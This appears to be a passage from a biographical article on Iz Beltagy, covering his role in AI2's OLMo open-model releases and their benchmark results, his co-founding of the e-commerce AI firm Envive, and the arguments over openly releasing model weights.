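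### What AI2 released

Unlike BigScience, AI2 released all of its model's training data. By the final version of the paper, the release consisted of:

- the parameters of four 7-billion-parameter models, which differed in architecture, optimiser and hardware, and one 1-billion-parameter model
- hundreds of intermediate versions, saved every 1,000 steps
- Dolma, the software used to build it, and a tool for searching and analysing large text collections
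- the code for training and running the models, and the training logs
- the evaluation code, including Paloma
- a version tuned as a chat assistant, with the data and code for tuning it

Researchers can also use the released files to reconstruct exactly which text the model was trained on at each step, and so check whether it learned a fact before or after training on a particular document. The code and parameters are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. AI2 also allowed developers to train other models on OLMo's output, which some companies' licences prohibited.

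Similar releases preceded OLMo. Groeneveld and colleagues named Pythia and BLOOM as the most open earlier models and acknowledged that another group, LLM360, had recently released similarly complete material. They said OLMo's advance was to narrow the gap between such models and Llama 2.

### Who did what

Envive has described Beltagy as the "creator" of OLMo. The paper has 43 authors, with Groeneveld first and Beltagy second. According to the statement of contributions in its first version, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Noah Smith, the last two authors, led the project. Both were also professors at the University of Washington.

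The statement divides the work into five areas and lists the contributors to each alphabetically. Beltagy appears under the training data, the training and architecture of the model, and its adaptation into a chat assistant, but not under evaluation or under licensing and risk assessment. Groeneveld, Akshita Bhagia, Jesse Dodge and Pete Walsh also appear in three areas, and nobody appears in more. The acknowledgements credit MosaicML's team with building the code base that OLMo's was based on. They also include thanks to Julien Launay, Beltagy's co-chair at BigScience, for discussions.

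Beltagy describes himself as OLMo's research lead, involved since before the project formally began. That fits the evidence much better than "creator", which overstates his role. He was one of the people who started OLMo, and he led its research and worked on most of the technical parts. But Hajishirzi and Smith were above him, and Groeneveld led the engineering and secured the computing time. On the Dolma paper, Luca Soldaini was first author and Kyle Lo was last author.

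### Tülu, source-aware training and the ACL awards

After pretraining alone, a language model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In 2023 Beltagy worked with Hajishirzi, Smith and others on Tülu, a series of models tuned to follow instructions. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Yizhong Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on a dozen public collections of instructions and answers. One collection improved coding and another improved reasoning, but none was best at everything, and a mixture gave the best results overall. Later that year, Tülu 2 added a second stage called direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same request and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

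The OLMo team applied both stages to OLMo-7B.

| Test | Before tuning | After instructions | After preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 28.3 | 47.3 | 46.1 |
| AlpacaEval (answers preferred to an older OpenAI model's) | not tested | 57.0 | 69.3 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful, informative answers) | 31.6 | 41.2 | 52.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.5 | 15.5 | 11.0 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 32.3 | 35.2 | 21.7 |
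| ToxiGen (toxic responses, lower is better) | 81.4 | 14.4 | 1.7 |

Instruction tuning improved every score. The preference stage made the model more pleasant to talk to and much less toxic, but worse at mathematics and other languages. The AlpacaEval figures warrant some caution because GPT-4 was the judge.

Beltagy also contributed to a method for getting a model to cite its sources. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues attached an identifier to each document during pretraining, so that the model learned to associate the identifier with the facts in the text. They then fine-tuned the model on questions whose answers ended with the identifier of the supporting document. The model could then cite documents for facts that had appeared only in pretraining, with little loss in its ability to predict text. The method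 worked well only if the researchers varied each document's text during training. They tested it on artificial biographies with a small model, so the paper doesn't show that it would work on trillions of tokens of web text.

The OLMo paper, by Groeneveld and colleagues, won the Best Theme Paper Award at ACL 2024, where the theme was open science, data and models. The Dolma paper won one of the conference's awards for best resource paper.

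### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

Beltagy didn't co-author the paper on either successor. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) described models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 4 to 6.6 trillion tokens. Like the first OLMo, the models used rotary embeddings and SwiGLU and had no biases, but their normalisation had learned scaling values and rescaled each layer's output instead of its input. This was one of several changes the team made because sudden jumps in error had disrupted earlier training runs.

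OLMo 2 also had a second stage of pretraining, which used 5 to 10% of the computation. Walsh and colleagues trained the model in this stage on the best web pages, academic papers and a large amount of synthetic mathematics. They cited *Don't Stop Pretraining*, the 2020 study Beltagy had worked on, as an earlier example of training in several stages. They ran the second stage three or four times with the data in different orders and averaged the parameters of the resulting models. OLMo 2 often matched or outperformed Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 for the computation it used.

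The institute, which now spells its name Ai2, released Olmo 3 on November 20, 2025, and an update, Olmo 3.1, on December 12, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3*. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters and can read about 65,000 tokens at a time. The Think versions write out their reasoning before answering. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) compared the largest with OLMo 2 and with Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

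| Test | OLMo 2 32B Instruct | Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10.6 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.4 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 77.1 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.4 | 57.5 | 67.3 |

Olmo trailed Qwen on knowledge but led on competition mathematics and following instructions, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Its improvement over OLMo 2 comes mostly from the move to written-out reasoning, so it is weaker evidence about pretraining. Training the original Olmo 3 Think took 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, excluding the research needed to develop the recipe.

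### The project in 2026

Much of the team then left. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in the spring of 2026, and board chair Bill Hilf said it was very hard for a nonprofit to pay for research on extremely large models. In May, GeekWire reported that at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft. They included Farhadi, Hajishirzi, Groeneveld and Lo, and also Walsh and Soldaini, who are listed first and second on the OLMo 2 paper. Smith stayed at Ai2. Ai2's main funder had also stopped providing an overall annual budget and was asking for individual proposals instead.

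Beltagy had left Ai2 in the meantime, but he came back. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), published on May 7, identifies him as research lead of the Olmo team. He compares the situation to the start of OLMo, with "disparate threads of research waiting to be woven together", and says the team's plans include new architectures, larger-scale pretraining, reinforcement learning and models that handle images as well as text. The announcement marked the opening of a computing cluster, part of a $152 million project that Smith leads with money from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia.

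The team recently returned to the problem Beltagy had tackled with Longformer, the amount of computation attention requires on long texts. Olmo Hybrid replaced some attention layers with recurrent ones, which process a text in order and carry forward a summary of fixed size. In some cases, it matched earlier models with as little as half the training data. In October 2026 Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models. BigScience had lacked such software.

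On November 30, 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Four-fifths of their layers are recurrent and the rest use full attention. Ai2 built them as a successor to Pythia for researchers with little computing power, and pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. The release includes 1,707 intermediate versions. The largest model averaged 56.5 on Ai2's set of tests, close to the 56.7 of SmolLM3, a model of similar size trained on more than twice as many tokens. A trend line fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points.

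## Co-founding Spiffy, later Envive, and his statements on open models

Beltagy co-founded Spiffy at about the same time as OLMo began. UC Irvine's *AI for Personalized Brand Engagement* dates its incorporation to the end of 2022, a few months before he became OLMo's research lead, although Envive (2025) gives 2023 as the founding year. Spiffy came out of the AI2 Incubator, the institute's programme for new companies, and announced its plans in December 2023. GeekWire reported that by then it had four staff, some paying customers and about $6 million from investors, including Point72 Ventures, Ascend and the incubator.

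Three of the four founders had worked at AI2. Beltagy became chief scientist, and Matthew Peters, his co-author on Longformer, became chief architect. Sameer Singh, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, who had joined AI2 as a fellow in 2021, became chief technology officer. He co-developed LIME, a widely used technique for explaining a model's individual decisions. The chief executive, Aniket Deosthali, had helped Walmart build a generative AI shopping assistant.

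Singh told UC Irvine that the founders were frustrated to see people use one giant model for everything. In their experience, a model specialised for one purpose was easier to control. Brands care about what an assistant says in their name, both for legal reasons and for tone. Beltagy's research offers some support for specialising. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, models usually did better on a task after further training on text from the same field. But that study used much smaller models and measured accuracy, so it doesn't show that specialised models are easier to control.

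Spiffy applied to register "Envive" as a trademark on March 14, 2025, according to TrademarkDir's *ENVIVE Trademark*, and later adopted it as its name. The company says the name comes from the Latin *vivere*, "to live". In September 2025 Envive, which then had about 30 employees, raised another $15 million in a round led by the Seattle investment firm Fuse, bringing its total to $20 million by its own count. It told GeekWire that it expected revenue to grow fivefold that year and the number of customers to triple. It didn't give its starting revenue, so it's hard to judge the size of the business from the forecast.

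### What Envive sells

Envive makes AI agents for online shops. One answers shoppers' questions and recommends products. Another handles searches in ordinary language, a third deals with customer support, and a fourth writes product descriptions and marketing text. On the website of Spanx, the shapewear company, shoppers ask Envive's agent questions such as what to wear under a low-backed wedding dress.

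Envive says it trains a separate model for each retailer on that retailer's catalogue, customer reviews, policies and style of writing. Before a model goes live, the company tests whether its answers sound like the brand, state product facts correctly and follow the retailer's policies. Fixed rules and filters then limit what it can say to shoppers. Envive keeps training the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that leads to good results. It judges the results by what shoppers do and uses them to adjust the questions the agent offers.

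The company's performance figures come from its own marketing. It reports that shoppers who use its main product are four times as likely to buy. People who ask about a product are probably more interested in buying it to begin with, so the software probably doesn't account for the whole difference. For the sunscreen brand Supergoop, Envive reports an 11.5% increase in the conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a purchase, and more than $5 million in extra revenue a year. Envive doesn't say in its summary what it compared these results with.

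Spanx sent 15% of its visitors to Envive's software on Black Friday and 90% by the following Monday. Splitting visitors at random lets a retailer measure the software's effect properly, but Envive's summary doesn't include the method or the results. For another customer, Coterie, Envive reports 56,000 conversations without a violation of the company's rules. Envive has also advertised a "safety score", which Spiffy put at 99.99 and attributed to unnamed industry benchmarks.

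### Beltagy on AI in commerce

In *How Leaders Should Measure AI’s Impact Across Channels*, a post for Envive, Beltagy advises retailers on how to judge whether AI is working. He tells them to use the measures they already trust, such as conversion rate, average order value and the cost of attracting a customer. He adds that businesses often overlook the savings from using AI to write product descriptions, correct inconsistent product names and answer questions that would otherwise go to support staff. Better descriptions may also bring in more visitors from search engines.

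The post contains no data and doesn't explain how to separate the effect of AI from that of a discount or a busy season. Beltagy's research papers dealt with this kind of problem by changing one thing at a time and comparing the results. A retailer could do the same by withholding the software from a random group of visitors.

Envive has also published two summaries of his views in its own words. In *The Future of AI in E-Commerce with Iz Beltagy*, he argues that developers rely too much on prompts, the written instructions given to a finished model. Prompts can set a model's manner, but he thinks it learns the finer points of what people want from examples of their behaviour. He therefore favours custom models over products that just put a new interface on ChatGPT. He also expects every online shopping platform to have an agent that helps customers find products and handles their purchases.

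This emphasis on data is consistent with most of his career. It is also a good argument for Envive's product, and the summary includes no comparison of a custom model with a well-prompted general one. General models have improved a great deal since his experiments with SciBERT, so those results can't show whether a custom model would do better now.

In Envive's *Is AI a bubble — or the beginning of durable value?*, Beltagy accepts that expectations of AI are inflated but thinks the technology is already useful. He compares the situation to the internet boom around 2000, when many companies failed although most of their ideas eventually worked. He thinks the gap between the promises and the technology is much smaller this time. The uses he cites are modest, such as answering product questions, which he puts at about 80% of customer support, and making sure a shopper's search returns results.

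### Two jobs at once

Beltagy worked for AI2 and Spiffy at the same time for more than a year. By his own account, AI2 promoted him to lead research scientist in July 2023, and Spiffy raised its seed funding that November, between the releases of Dolma and the first OLMo models. In 2024 he still listed both jobs as current.

In its biography of Beltagy, Envive says he led OLMo before he co-founded the company, and Spiffy gave the same order in an older biography. This order can't be right, since he became OLMo's research lead in March 2023, after Spiffy was incorporated, and was still representing the project in public in May 2024.

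It is unclear when Beltagy left AI2. The older biography, which must predate the company's 2025 name change, already described his OLMo role as over. Yet in September 2025 GeekWire called him "a lead researcher at AI2". The same article noted that Peters had left the institute the year before, so GeekWire had updated at least some of the founders' details since 2023. Beltagy may have stopped leading OLMo some time before he left the institute. He isn't an author of the OLMo 2 paper, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

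He therefore left between May 2024 and the spring of 2026. By May 7, 2026, he was back at Ai2 as research lead of the Olmo team. Envive's biography of him lists him as the company's chief scientist and doesn't mention his return.

### What he has said about openness

In May 2024 OLMo won Innovation of the Year at the GeekWire Awards, where Seattle's technology community chooses the winners by public vote. Beltagy accepted the award for AI2. In his speech, which GeekWire (2024) edited for length, he said OLMo's aim was to make AI more open, accessible and easier to use. He thanked people across AI2, its outside partners and the open-source community, whose work the team had built on.

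He also recalled that when the project began, the team wondered whether open models had a place in a field dominated by proprietary ones. A year later, he said, it was clear that open-source models were "playing an active role" in AI research and engineering. OLMo supports this claim, since it drew on Meta's Llama and MosaicML's code.

He had discussed the project at more length in June 2023, two months before AI2 released Dolma. In a half-hour episode of NLP Highlights, he and Dirk Groeneveld talked about how large language models are usually built, what it means to open-source one, and what new research questions this would let people answer. That October, by his own account, he gave a talk on OLMo and open language models at a symposium organised by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

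### The argument over openness and risk

In the OLMo paper, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues argued more fully for openness. They held that researchers need access to powerful, fully open models to study them scientifically, including their biases and potential risks, because the details of training affect how a model behaves and commercial developers now kept those details private.

Suppose a model tends to assume that nurses are women. Anyone who can put questions to the model can measure this bias, but finding where it came from requires more than the model's parameters. A researcher also needs the training text, to count how often nurses are women in it, and the intermediate versions of the model, to see when the bias appeared. Testing the explanation also requires the training code, to train a new model on altered text.

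The authors also gave the practical reason that others can build on a released model instead of spending more money and energy to train their own from scratch.

But a developer can't take back a model after releasing it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, block a user or shut the model down. Once the parameters are public, anyone can copy them and run the model privately. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers limited protection, because users can undo it with further training. With OLMo they don't need to, because AI2 also released the model as it was before being tuned as an assistant, and that version gave toxic responses far more often.

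Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues acknowledged that people might use their models in unintended and harmful ways. They expected openness to speed up work on these harms too, because more people could study them and develop remedies. This is a good answer when the remedy goes into the next model, for example by correcting a bias in the training text. It is much less convincing for deliberate misuse, because people can keep using the old version.

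Their other reply was that several developers had released comparable models under permissive licences during the previous year, so a stricter licence for OLMo wouldn't remove the overall risk. This is persuasive for the first OLMo models, because the larger one was no better than Llama 2 or Falcon and so gave a malicious user very little that they didn't already have.

The same reasoning wouldn't justify releasing a model far more capable than any already available. If many developers rely on it, each can point to the models already released, and each new release helps justify the next, even if together the releases increase the risk.

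Supporters and critics of open release also disagree about whether outside research requires fully public access. A developer could give the data and parameters only to approved researchers. BigScience limited access to some of BLOOM's training data and published the parameters under a licence that prohibited certain harmful uses. OLMo's licence has no such prohibitions. The argument for AI2's choice is that an application process can exclude researchers without the right connections, and a licence does little to stop someone who is prepared to break it. But screening applicants would have given AI2 at least some control over who gets the model.

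The paper is weak evidence of Beltagy's own views on these risks, because it presents a collective position and its statement of contributions doesn't list him among those who worked on licensing and risk assessment. In his award speech and in Envive's accounts of his views, he doesn't discuss the misuse of released models, catastrophic risk, alignment or regulation.

### How open Envive is

Envive sells a commercial product and presents its technology as proprietary. As Spiffy, it contrasted itself with OpenAI, which it criticised for keeping its models closed. Spiffy called its own model "100% editable", meaning that a retailer could change how the model behaved towards shoppers. This is very different from OLMo's openness, since Spiffy didn't offer the public its parameters, training data or code in that comparison. Envive now promises each retailer its own model, with no data shared between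 retailers.

Envive's *Why the Team Behind Your AI Platform Matters More Than You Think* credits Beltagy with ensuring that the company's agents "are not black boxes", but doesn't specify what a customer or an outside researcher can inspect. Envive does argue that businesses should own their models. Its unsigned article *The Financial Inevitability of Custom AI Models* warns that a business renting a model from a supplier such as OpenAI has little control over the model's price or changes in its behaviour between versions. A business can avoid both problems with a private model.
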